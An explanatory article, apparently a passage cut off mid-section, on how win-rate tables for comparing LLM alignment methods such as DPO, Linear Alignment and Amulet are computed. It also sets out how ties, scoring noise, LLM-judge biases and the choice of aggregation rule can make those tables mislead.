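# Win-rate tables for comparing alignment methods across models, datasets and preferences: how to compute them and how they mislead

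## What these tables compare, and what "win rate" means in them

An alignment method is a procedure that makes a language model's answers fit stated preferences better. The preferences can be ones that nearly everybody shares, such as helpfulness, or those of a single user who likes short answers. To show that a new method beats existing ones, many researchers run every method on many combinations, or settings, of language model, test questions and preference. They print the scores in a large table and summarize it with the percentage of settings in which the new method was best, such as 75%. Papers often call this figure a "win rate", but two other quantities have the same name, and the three can differ greatly on the same set of answers.

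### Training the model or steering its output

Some alignment methods change the model itself. The standard example is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) and which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes as the most widely used method of its family. DPO starts from a collection of prompts, each with two answers, one of which people have marked as the better. For each pair, training pushes down this quantity:

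loss = −log σ( β · [ log( p(w) / p₀(w) ) − log( p(l) / p₀(l) ) ] )

Here w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, p is the probability the model gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability the same model gave it before training. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how firmly training holds the model near its starting point. The loss shrinks as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence on the next update. DPO does this in one stage, where earlier practice needed two. Developers first trained a reward model, which gives an answer a numerical quality score, and then used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce high-scoring answers.

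Training is expensive when preferences differ from person to person, because a developer who wants to suit each user has to collect data and train again for each one, and again whenever someone's preferences change. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two users who ask for a view on gene editing. One wants clinical data with the uncertainties stated, while the other is better served by a comparison with an eraser that fixes mistakes in a recipe.

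Other methods therefore leave the model unchanged and intervene while it generates text. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a decoding procedure picks one. An alignment method can alter those probabilities before the pick. The user's wishes are usually stated in a preference prompt, an instruction such as "Your answer should be concise as much as possible."

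### Why authors test on a grid

A single test on a single model could easily mislead, though it would take less work. *Linear Alignment* (Gao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to several models and measured their accuracy on questions about users' personal preferences. Mistral-7B rose from 66.1 to 77.2, but Llama-2-7B-Chat rose only from 53.8 to 57.1, and the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat got slightly worse on questions about technology. Readers who saw only the Mistral result would have expected too much of the method on other models.

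A method's results can also vary with the preference and the dataset. A technique that makes answers more cheerful may not help make them shorter, and a method that handles short factual questions may struggle with open-ended ones. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found no unified evaluation across studies in this area, so each group of researchers builds its own.

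These tables compare alignment methods across a grid of underlying models (the language models to which every method is applied), datasets of test prompts, and preferences. Each combination, such as Mistral-7B with a given set of questions and the preference for concise answers, is a cell. Every method gets one score in each cell, normally an average over all the prompts in the dataset.

One method rarely wins every cell of a wide grid. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the large benchmark HELM, points out that when two whole models are compared on a broad enough set of tests, each is nearly always better on some of them, so calling either one better requires a judgement about which tests matter more. Using the percentage of cells won also involves such a judgement, because it gives every cell the same weight.

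### The Amulet comparison

*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) is a good example because it reports every method's score in every cell, so anyone can redo the arithmetic. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025, describes a method of the same name that acts during generation.

Their main grid has 64 cells, one for each combination of four underlying models, four datasets and four preferences. The models are Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The datasets, from which they took only the questions, are HelpSteer (1,236 prompts), Truthful QA (811), UltraChat (3,845) and Personal (548, from Gao and colleagues). The preferences are for creative, verbose, concise and uplifting answers, and an appendix covers four more. The score in each cell is the average that a reward model, ArmoRM-8B, gave the answers for following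 instructions.

Five methods compete in every cell.

- Base is the underlying model with the user's question and nothing else.
- Pref is the same model with the preference prompt added.
- BS16 is beam search, a decoding procedure that keeps several promising partial answers going at once instead of committing to one token at a time. The 16 is the number of partial answers it keeps.
- Linear Alignment (LA) is the method of Gao and colleagues. It runs the model with and without the preference prompt, takes the difference between the two sets of token probabilities, and moves the output one step further in that direction. The size of the step is a setting.
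- Amulet uses the same difference but takes many smaller decisions about it. For each token it adjusts the probabilities over dozens of rounds, each time pushing them further from what the model would have done without the preference prompt, while a penalty stops them from straying too far from where they began.

LA and Amulet are closely related, since both amplify whatever change the preference prompt makes, on the theory that the model responds to the prompt in the right way but too weakly.

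An invented example shows how Amulet amplifies a preference. Suppose an answer can open with only two tokens, the direct "Paris" or the filler "Well", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 without a preference prompt. A request for concision shifts these to 0.4 and 0.6, so under Pref the answer would still usually open with "Well". Amulet's first round multiplies each token's shifted probability by a power of the ratio between its probabilities with and without the prompt. The power is about 0.95 under the settings Zhang and colleagues chose. The ratio is 2 for "Paris" and 0.75 for "Well", so after the results are rescaled to sum to one, "Paris" has a probability of 0.63. A second round raises it to 0.74.

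Here are three of the 64 cells.

| Underlying model | Dataset | Preference | Base | Pref | BS16 | LA | Amulet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Personal | creative | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Qwen2-7B | HelpSteer | uplifting | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Llama-2-7B | HelpSteer | concise | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

Amulet scores highest in the top two rows and LA in the bottom one. Zhang and colleagues report that Amulet was best in 75% of cells over the whole grid, LA in 20%, BS16 in 3%, Pref in 2% and Base in none. These percentages correspond to 48, 13, 2, 1 and 0 cells.

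Win rates for individual models and preferences differ a good deal from the average. Amulet was best in all 16 cells that used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but in only 9 of the 16 (56.2%) that used Qwen2-7B-Instruct. By preference, its win rate ranged from 50% for verbose to 93.8% for creative.

### Three quantities with one name

The 75% is a share of best cells, meaning the percentage of cells in which a method has the highest score. Zhang and colleagues call it a "win rate (percentage of the highest scores)", and the project page for *Amulet* uses the same words. Each cell yields exactly one win, so an UltraChat cell with 3,845 prompts counts as much as a Personal cell with 548. Zhang and colleagues also write that Amulet improved the win rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat by 200% compared with LA. This means that Amulet was best in 12 cells and LA in 4, not that the answers were three times as good.

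Elsewhere in the literature, "win rate" more often means a judged win rate, the percentage of prompts on which a judge prefers one method's answer to another's. The judge may be a person or a language model, called an LLM judge. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 compare machine summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time, and those of PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning method, won 57%.

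A judged win rate means little unless the reader knows what the opponent was. When Rafailov and colleagues tested the same two systems on news articles, DPO beat the human summaries only 36% of the time and PPO 26%. Both lost more often than they won, but DPO still did better than PPO. Ties also make win rates harder to interpret. In GPT-4's comparison of LA with the plain Vicuna-7B model, Gao and colleagues report that LA won 41% of the time, tied 40% and lost 19%, so it won more than twice as often as it lost despite a win rate below 50%.

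Zhang and colleagues also report win rates judged by GPT-4o, and here using the same name for two measures is misleading. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Amulet had the best score in 56.2% of cells, its smallest share for any model. With the same model on the Personal dataset, GPT-4o preferred Amulet's answers to LA's 62.2% of the time, which the paper treats as a better result than the one in the main table. It may well be good news for Amulet, but the two percentages aren't comparable. The 62.2% is a share of prompts, on one dataset and against one opponent, while the 56.2% is a share of cells, over four datasets and against four opponents.

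The remaining quantity, the mean pairwise win rate, is the share of competitors that a method beats in each cell, averaged over all cells. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) explains that HELM ranks language models this way, with test scenarios as the cells, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) defines it formally. A method gets partial credit in cells where it beats some competitors but not all. In the bottom row of the table above, Amulet comes second to LA by 0.01 and beats the other three of its four competitors. That cell adds nothing to Amulet's share of best cells, but it counts as 75% in its mean pairwise win rate.

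These numbers can differ widely for the same results. Suppose we test a new method and an old one on 64 cells of 1,000 prompts each, and in every cell the new method gives the better answer to 510 prompts and the old one to the other 490. If the scorer gives 1 to the better answer and 0 to the worse, the new method averages 0.51 in every cell and the old one 0.49. The new method's share of best cells is then 100%, and so is its mean pairwise win rate, because it has only one competitor. Its judged win rate is 51% if the judge agrees with the scorer. An author could truthfully write that the new method won in every setting they tried, even though a user who switched to it would get the worse answer to 49% of these prompts.

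The two measures can also differ in the opposite direction. Suppose that in every cell the new method scores 0.01 higher on 90% of the prompts and 0.20 lower on the rest. It wins 90% of the prompts, but its share of best cells is zero, because the large losses outweigh the small gains and make its average lower in every cell.

Amulet's own results are far from either extreme. On three of the four datasets, GPT-4o preferred Amulet's answer to LA's on more than half of the prompts for nearly every combination of model and preference that Zhang and colleagues had it judge. Amulet's lowest win rate on the Personal dataset was 47%, for concise answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat, and another 21% of those comparisons were tied.

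## Deciding which method wins a single cell

To fill in a cell, researchers run every method on every prompt, score the answers and average each method's scores. The method with the highest average wins the cell. In the cell for uplifting answers from Mistral-7B on the Personal dataset, each of the five methods answered 548 prompts. Amulet won with an average of 0.46, compared with 0.45 for LA, 0.42 for both Pref and BS16, and 0.41 for Base.

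The share of cells a method wins doesn't reflect the size of each win. Amulet's lead of 0.01 here counts as much as its lead of 0.16 with Llama-3.1-8B on the creative preference. So it matters a good deal whether the small lead would hold up in a second run and whether another scorer would pick the same winner.

### When a lead is only noise

The margin between two methods in a cell is the average of their differences on each prompt. How far chance could move it depends on how much those differences vary and on how many prompts there are:

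standard error of the margin = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences and n is the number of prompts. If two methods were equally good, the margin would be more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only about 5% of the time, so researchers commonly treat smaller margins as noise.

Zhang and colleagues print averages without standard deviations, so s has to be assumed. If s is 0.15, the standard error with 548 prompts is 0.15 / 23.4, or 0.0064, and a margin has to exceed 0.013 to count as more than noise. Amulet's lead of 0.01 is too small, and would pass only if s were below about 0.12. The same s gives a different threshold for each dataset because the number of prompts differs.

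| Dataset | Prompts | Margin needed if s = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 548 | 0.013 |
| Truthful QA | 811 | 0.010 |
| HelpSteer | 1,236 | 0.008 |
| UltraChat | 3,845 | 0.005 |

The formula uses differences because some prompts are hard for every method, and subtracting the scores removes that shared difficulty. If each method's scores had a standard deviation of 0.15 and the two sets had a correlation of 0.5, the differences would also have a standard deviation of 0.15. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give 0.21 instead and raise the required margin on Personal to 0.018.

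Even this test favors the winner of a cell, because it is meant for two methods chosen in advance. Five equally good methods with equally noisy scores would still produce a winner in every cell, and each would win about a fifth of the time.

The noise comes partly from the choice of prompts, since another 548 questions would have given a different average, and partly from the answers, since a model that samples its tokens at random writes something different each time. When each method answers each prompt once, the standard error covers both sources. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separated the two across many pairs of models and found that the noise from sampled answers is typically larger. Researchers can reduce it by generating several answers to each prompt and averaging the scores. On HumanEval, which has only 164 questions, Wang estimates that an unpaired comparison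 of two models needs a gap of 11 percentage points to be significant. Pairing the questions lowers that to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The five methods in Amulet's table involve no training. Methods that do, such as DPO, add another source of noise, because training shuffles the data and starts from random numbers. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters five times with each of 20 DPO variants and tested the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Plain DPO averaged 49.76%, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points between runs. A variant called ORPO averaged 4.12 points more, but the difference was not statistically significant after the study corrected for its many comparisons. Runs varied less in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), where the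 standard deviation over three runs was 0.3 to 0.5 points and the gains over ordinary DPO were about 4 points. A standard error calculated over prompts can't show how much a method's results vary between training runs, because it describes only one trained model.

### Ties and rounding

Zhang and colleagues print scores to two decimals, and at that precision Amulet alone has the top score in 45 of the 64 cells, or 70%. (This count and the others in this part are recomputed from their main table.) Their published figure of 75%, or 48 cells, therefore includes three ties for first, all with Mistral-7B. Amulet ties with LA in two of these, and in the third, verbose answers on Personal, all five methods score 0.30. In five more cells, other methods tie for first and Amulet scores lower.

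The unrounded scores may well separate these ties. The published percentages add up to 100, which suggests that each cell went to a single method. But the paper gives no rule for ties, and its figures for LA are inconsistent. An overall share of 20% means 13 cells, while the leads over LA that the paper reports for individual models (200%, 121% and 49.9%) imply 4, 5 and 6 cells, 15 in total. Counting two tied cells differently in the two places would explain the difference.

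With only the printed scores to go on, a reader could treat the eight tied cells in any of three ways.

| Treatment of a tie for first place | Amulet | LA |
|---|---|---|
| Credit every tied method with a full win | 75.0% | 28.1% |
| Split one win equally among the tied methods | 72.2% | 21.9% |
| Set the tied cells aside | 80.4% | 19.6% |

Giving every tied method full credit makes the shares add up to more than 100% and counts a five-way tie as much as a clear win. Setting ties aside gives Amulet its highest figure, because it was behind in five of the eight cells that drop out. It also discards the cells where the choice of method made the least difference, and a prospective user would want to know about those. Splitting the win seems the best default, but it would be better still if authors published a third decimal. On UltraChat, if the assumed spread is about right, a gap of 0.006 would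 be more than noise, and rounding to two decimals can hide it.

A stricter approach is to call a cell undecided unless the lead is large enough. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes a model of this kind for chatbot contests, due to Rao and Kupper, in which two competitors tie whenever the difference between their performances in a contest falls below a threshold. In Amulet's table, the top two methods are within 0.01 of each other in 24 of the 64 cells. If those cells count as undecided, Amulet wins 38 of the other 40 and LA wins 2. Amulet's share of the whole grid then falls from 75% to 59%, but it wins 95% of the decided cells. The undecided cells all come from three of the four models. With the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, Amulet's smallest lead was 0.03.

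The same problem arises on individual prompts, because a judge can call a tie. Zhang and colleagues count a tie as half a win for each side when they turn GPT-4o's verdicts into ratings to compare settings of their method. In the comparison of LA with Vicuna-7B described earlier, that rule would raise LA's win rate from 41% to 61%, and leaving the ties out would raise it to 68%.

### Two scorers, two different pictures

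Using more prompts or reporting more decimals can't help if the scorer measures the wrong thing. For their main table, Zhang and colleagues wanted a reward model trained on the preferences they were testing, but found it difficult to get suitable data. They instead used the instruction-following score from ArmoRM-8B, a general reward model that ranked second on a public leaderboard at the time. They used GPT-4o as a second scorer, giving it the question, the preference and two answers. It had to choose the answer that fitted the preference better "without including unnecessary or irrelevant details", or call a tie.

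Which preferences Amulet does well on depends on the scorer. Under ArmoRM, Amulet is the best method in 75% of cells for concise but only 50% for verbose. Under GPT-4o, concise is Amulet's weakest of the four preferences, although it still beats LA there on 61.7% of prompts.

Part of this reversal comes from the mismatch in coverage described earlier, since these GPT-4o figures cover only Personal. On Personal, Amulet's average ArmoRM score is barely higher than LA's, by 0.045 for concise answers and 0.038 for verbose ones (recomputed).

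Other disagreements are harder to explain. With Qwen2-7B on Personal, Amulet's average under ArmoRM is higher than LA's for creative and concise answers and lower for verbose and uplifting ones. For verbose answers it scores 0.28, the lowest of the five methods. Yet in all four cells GPT-4o preferred Amulet to every other method on more than 54% of prompts, and to LA on 62.2% on average. Amulet may have won most prompts by a little and lost the rest by a lot, as in the earlier example. Or one of the scorers may be wrong about what a verbose answer should look like. With Llama-3.1-8B, Amulet's sample answer to a question about travel scams opens with "What an **intricately complex** and **vitally essential** concern", and readers could disagree about whether that is a good verbose answer.

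Reward models are known to have difficulty judging individual tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao et al., 2026) tested them on pairs of answers of similar general quality, one of which met a particular user's requirements while the other avoided them. The best model tested picked the right answer 75.94% of the time in its best subject area, where guessing would give 50%. ArmoRM wasn't tested. The result also overstates the problem for a table like Amulet's, because the models in the main test didn't receive the user's profile, and a request for concise answers is much easier to check than preferences the user hasn't stated.

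### The order of the answers

An LLM judge's verdict on two answers often depends on which one it reads first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) gave three judges 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs, Qwen-3-4B on 44.4% and Llama3-8B on 76.2%.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, ran a larger test in which four open-weight models made 9,312 judgments on 194 prompts. Swapping the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of pairs. A judge that guessed without regard to order would reverse itself half the time, so a rate above 50% must come from a systematic bias towards one position. These judges chose the first answer 77.8% of the time.

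The same judge's position bias can change direction from one study to another. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small study, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) found that the same model leaned strongly towards the second answer on SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries. Researchers therefore can't use the bias measured in one paper to correct the results of another.

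Position bias can be large enough to make one of two equally good methods win. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, found that when the two responses were shown in both orders, judges chose whichever came first both times in 16.4% of comparisons of overall quality, and whichever came second in 5.4%. If two methods were equally good, one always appeared first, and the remaining verdicts split evenly, the method shown first would win 55.5% of prompts.

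Randomizing the order removes this advantage on average. Judging every pair in both orders, and calling it a tie when the verdicts conflict, removes it for each pair but takes twice as many judgments. Awuni and colleagues point out that the tie rule also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. That loss may be small. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) compared four judges' verdicts with reference answers and found that verdicts that changed with the order were right only 47–51% of the time, against 60–69% for stable ones. Zhang and colleagues describe neither precaution for their GPT-4o comparisons, so readers can't tell how much of the 62.2% depends on order.

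Scoring answers one at a time avoids this problem, but the layout of a written rubric can still affect an LLM judge's scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that reordering the rubric changed the top-scoring answer on 15–41% of prompts.

### Length and style

Judges also tend to favour longer answers. On a set of medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better (95% interval 1.20 to 1.43), after allowing for the model that wrote it and its position. Longer medical answers might be better, so a fair test also needs people's opinions. In *PRIMEAPE*, when people called two answers equal and the judge didn't, the judge chose the longer one 68.7% of the time. The bias varies between judges. Compared with people, GPT-4o-mini favoured long answers by an extra 11.3 points, while Qwen2.5-7B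 favoured them slightly less. The bias can also be mild, as in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), where the longer answer won only 53.7% of 149,290 comparisons.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. They rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, then asked people, four reward models and three LLM judges (including GPT-4o) which version was better. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. The LLM judges chose the flattering version in roughly 75–85% of cases, while people chose it about half the time.

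Biases like these do little harm when all the methods in a cell write in a similar style, because every score moves by a similar amount. They matter more for methods such as LA and Amulet, which are designed to exaggerate a style. A bias toward longer answers would help Amulet when the user wants verbose answers and hurt it when the user wants concise ones. GPT-4o's ranking differs from ArmoRM's in this direction, but there are other possible explanations, and choosing between them would require comparing answer lengths.

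The best-known correction is the length-controlled win rate, which dates from 2024 and belongs to the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0. This has 805 prompts and an LLM judge that compares each answer with one from a reference model. As *SP^2DPO* (2026) explains, the procedure fits a logistic regression to the verdicts, with separate terms for quality and for the difference in length, and then works out what the win rate would have been with a length difference of zero. In simplified form:

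probability of a win = σ(quality term + length term)

Suppose the quality term is 0.2 and the length term 0.4. The raw win rate is σ(0.6), or 65%, and the length-controlled rate is σ(0.2), or 55%.

Correcting for length can change which method wins. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (2026) reports that, on a Llama-3 base model, SelectiveDPO, a DPO variant, had a raw win rate of 30.43% and DPO 16.77%. With length controlled, SelectiveDPO fell to 8.85% and DPO to 9.37%. The raw lead of nearly 14 points is many times the standard errors of 1.8 and 1.3, so if length isn't what users want, testing more prompts would only have made a reader more confident in the wrong conclusion.

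For a preference such as "verbose", the user wants length, so controlling for it would remove what the comparison is meant to test. Length control also leaves other biases in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that when developers correct a reward model for length alone and then train a language model against it, training can favor features such as flattery and a confident tone instead. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct for several features together by retraining reward models on pairs in which the exaggerated answer was marked as worse, but disagreement with people fell only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

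### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may also favour answers from models of its own family, such as one Qwen model judging another. This is hard to measure because the family's answers might really be better. Awuni and colleagues therefore held the answers fixed and changed the judge. Each of the four families received between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. The simpler method of comparing how one judge treats different families had made the strongest family (Qwen) look heavily biased and the weakest (Yi) look almost impartial. *Play Favorites* (2025) found such favouritism in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones, so the evidence on Llama is mixed.

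This bias matters most in tables that compare different models. Within one of Amulet's cells, every answer comes from the same underlying model, so a judge's bias toward that model's family should help all five methods about equally. It may not cancel completely, though. Awuni and colleagues found that judges favored text they could predict more easily, and that this preference was associated with a good part of the family effect. Methods that push a model away from its usual wording might therefore lose a little.

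### Checking the scorer against people

A more general remedy is to measure the judge's error rates on a sample that people have also judged, and then work backwards. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this for verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect", and the same arithmetic works for a choice between two methods if there are no ties. Suppose the judge agrees with people 80% of the time when they prefer method A, but only 60% of the time when they prefer B. Then:

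true win rate of A = (observed rate + 0.60 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.60 − 1)

An observed win rate of 60% becomes 50%, and A's apparent lead was entirely the judge's doing.

The two error rates are estimates, so the corrected figure has a wider margin of error than the raw one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises authors not to assume that one set of error rates fits every competitor, because the rates can differ from one model's answers to another's. It adds that in a near-tie even a modest leftover bias can produce a false winner. Checking every method separately in every cell of a grid like Amulet's would take 320 samples of human judgments. Authors with a smaller budget could start with the 24 cells where the top two methods are within 0.01 of each other.

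## Combining the cells into one figure

Once every method has a score in every cell, we need a rule to combine those scores into one figure per method. The choice of rule can decide which method wins. Here are invented scores for three methods in five cells.

| Method | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
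| B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

A is best in cells 1 and 2, B in cell 3 and C in cell 5, while B and C tie for first in cell 4. If the tie counts as half a win for each, A wins the largest share of cells, 40%, compared with 30% each for B and C. But A comes last in the other three cells and B never comes last, so B has the best average rank, 1.7, compared with 2.1 for C and 2.2 for A. C has the highest mean score, but without cell 5 its mean would be the lowest of the three.

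All of these calculations are correct. A ranks first most often, B is the safest choice if you don't know which cell your case will resemble, and C is the best choice if it resembles cell 5.

### Rules that use only the order

The share of best cells, the simplest rule, takes no account of whether a method that missed first place came second or last. The mean pairwise win rate does. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, use it to rank forecasting models on 100 tasks, and define it as follows, with R for the number of cells and M for the number of methods:

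mean pairwise win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / (R × (M − 1))

Each comparison with one competitor in one cell counts as a win, a tie or a loss. A method's win rate is the chance that it beats a randomly chosen competitor in a randomly chosen cell, with a tie counting as half a win. In the invented table, B beats A in three cells, beats C in three and ties with C in one. That gives B 6.5 out of a possible 10, or 65%. C gets 45% and A gets 40%.

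A method's average rank is the mean of its ranks across the cells, where 1 is the best and M the worst. Tied methods each get the average of the places they occupy, so B and C, which tie for first in cell 4, each get 1.5 there. The Borda count, which comes from voting, gives a method M − 1 points for each first place, M − 2 for each second and so on down to zero, then adds up the points. B's total is 6.5.

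Average rank, Borda count and mean pairwise win rate look like three separate pieces of evidence, but they always put the methods in the same order. Shchur and colleagues prove this for average rank in a few lines. Suppose that in some cell, a competitors score higher than our method and t tie with it. Its rank is

rank = 1 + a + t/2

It beats the remaining M − 1 − a − t competitors and gets half credit for the ties, so its win rate in that cell is

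(M − 1 − a − t + t/2) / (M − 1) = 1 − (a + t/2) / (M − 1) = 1 − (rank − 1) / (M − 1)

Averaging both sides over the cells gives

mean pairwise win rate = 1 − (average rank − 1) / (M − 1)

For B this is 1 − 0.7/2, or 65%, as before. A better average rank always means a higher win rate, so neither measure is additional evidence for the other. The Borda total is the win rate multiplied by R × (M − 1), so it adds no evidence either.

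The proof requires every method to have a score in every cell. *Who is the Winning Algorithm?* (Painsky, 2026) seems to contradict it by reporting that, in a published comparison of 20 models over 111 datasets, CatBoost came second by average rank but ResNet came second by Borda count. This can't happen with complete rankings and the usual definitions, so the two calculations probably used different parts of the data or treated ties differently.

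Applying these rules to Amulet's grid doesn't change the order of the five methods, but it greatly changes the gap between the top two. The first column has the published shares, and the others are recomputed from the printed scores.

| Method | Share of best cells | Mean pairwise win rate | Average rank | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amulet | 75% | 86.5% | 1.54 | 0.441 |
| LA | 20% | 78.7% | 1.85 | 0.411 |
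| BS16 | 3% | 47.7% | 3.09 | 0.375 |
| Pref | 2% | 31.6% | 3.73 | 0.364 |
| Base | 0% | 5.5% | 4.78 | 0.348 |

LA's share of best cells is much closer to BS16's than to Amulet's, but its mean pairwise win rate is just behind Amulet's and far ahead of every other method's. The two measures differ because LA nearly always comes second when it doesn't win. A method other than Amulet scored higher than LA in only one of the 64 cells, verbose answers from Qwen2-7B on Personal.

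Painsky points out a weakness of average rank: it gives a difference in rank the same weight wherever it occurs. Moving from fifth place to first improves the average as much as moving from 25th to 21st, though the second change usually interests no one. This hardly matters when there are only five methods.

### Bradley-Terry scores

The Bradley-Terry model, whose scores are often called Elo ratings, gives each method j a strength θ(j) and assumes that

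probability that j beats k = σ( θ(j) − θ(k) )

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. Researchers choose the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable.

When every method competes in every cell, this more elaborate calculation gives the same ranking as mean pairwise win rate. Shchur and colleagues prove this using the fact that, at the best fit, each method's expected number of wins under the model equals its actual number. If j has a higher fitted strength than k, its expected win rate is higher than k's against every third method and above half against k itself. So j has more expected wins than k, and therefore more actual wins.

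Fitting the model to the invented table, with A's strength set at zero, gives B a strength of about 0.69 and C about 0.14, which ranks the three methods in the same order as their win rates. The model then gives B a 67% chance of beating A and a 63% chance of beating C, while the table has 60% and 70%. Both pairs add up to 130%, so the model matches B's total but not its individual results.

The equivalence can fail when some pairs meet more often than others, as in public contests where each visitor compares two chatbots. A chatbot that has mostly faced weak opponents will have an inflated win rate, and the Bradley-Terry model corrects for that. A complete grid has no such imbalance. The model also fails when one method wins every comparison. Amulet was best in all 16 cells with Llama-3.1-8B, so its fitted strength on those cells alone would be infinite.

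Painsky's more basic objection is that the Bradley-Terry model assumes a pattern of wins and losses that real performance often doesn't follow. If the methods' scores are independent and normally distributed with different means, their win probabilities can't be written in Bradley-Terry form.

### Pairwise majority

Another approach is to compare the methods two at a time. One method beats another if it scores higher in more cells than it scores lower, and a method that beats all the others is the overall winner. B wins in the invented table. Amulet wins in Amulet's grid, where it scored higher than LA in 45 cells, lower in 16 and the same in three (recomputed).

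Majority comparisons don't always agree with the averages. *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared six ways of fitting a 7-billion-parameter model to users' preferences, with GPT-4 as the judge. One was the original model, which was not given the preferences, and another was a version trained by reinforcement learning on general preferences. The trained version won 55.5% of its direct comparisons with the original. But its average win rate over all five opponents was 43.6%, slightly below the original's 44.0%, because it did worse than the original against three of the other four. A developer choosing between just these two would want the direct comparison.

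There may also be no overall winner. Suppose three methods finish in the order A, B, C in one cell, B, C, A in another and C, A, B in a third. Then A beats B in two of the three cells, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two. Each method's average rank is 2, so comparing average ranks at least gives a tie, while pairwise majority gives a cycle.

### What 200% measures

Of the rules so far, only mean score takes into account how much better one method was than another. The improvements over LA that Zhang and colleagues report for individual models are ratios of cells won. The table compares them with the recomputed mean scores over each model's 16 cells to show how much the size of the differences can matter.

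| Underlying model | Reported improvement in win rate | LA mean score | Amulet mean score | Increase in mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 200% | 0.390 | 0.415 | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 121% | 0.408 | 0.415 | 1.7% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.9% | 0.408 | 0.411 | 0.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | none given | 0.436 | 0.523 | 19.9% |

A reader who took the 200% for an improvement in quality would be wrong by a factor of about 30. Amulet improved the scores more on Llama-3.1-8B than on any other model, but the ratio can't be calculated there because LA won no cells, which makes the denominator zero.

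The percentages in the last column need some caution too, because they depend on where the reward model's scale starts. Adding 1 to every score would leave the rankings and margins unchanged, but the 6.4% would become 1.8%. Margins are safer. Across all 64 cells, Amulet's margin over LA has a mean of 0.030 and a median of 0.02.

Even the average margin can mislead, because about 71% of the total comes from Llama-3.1-8B. The margin averages 0.087 on that model and only 0.012 on the other three. For verbose answers, Amulet leads LA by 0.019 on average, but it would be very slightly behind without Llama-3.1-8B.

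Ignoring the size of wins can also understate a new method's advantage. Amulet beat LA in 45 cells by an average of 0.048, and lost in 16 by an average of 0.014 and never by more than 0.03. According to this reward model, a user who switched from LA to Amulet would therefore risk little, which the 75% win rate doesn't show.

### Why researchers count anyway

The main argument for counting is that scores on different scales can't sensibly be averaged. Painsky gives the example of two datasets, one with typical errors around 0.1 and the other around 100. Suppose a new method halves the error on the first, from 0.1 to 0.05, and makes the second 1% worse, from 100 to 101. The mean error rises from 50.05 to 50.53, which hides the large improvement on the first dataset. If you count cells instead, each method wins one.

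This argument is strongest for grids that mix different kinds of measurement, such as accuracy on one dataset and a judge's rating on another. It is weaker for Amulet's table, where the same reward model scored everything. Even there, concise cells influence the mean more than verbose ones, because Amulet's average lead over Base is 0.13 for concise answers and 0.05 for verbose ones (recomputed). The concise lead may be larger only because the reward model spreads its scores more widely when it judges concise answers.

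Counting isn't the only way to deal with different scales. Shchur and colleagues acknowledge that win rates ignore the size of differences (and that they change when new competitors join), so they report a second figure alongside them. They divide each model's error on a task by the error of a fixed, simple baseline, and combine the ratios with a geometric mean:

skill score = 1 − exp( average over tasks of log( model's error / baseline's error ) )

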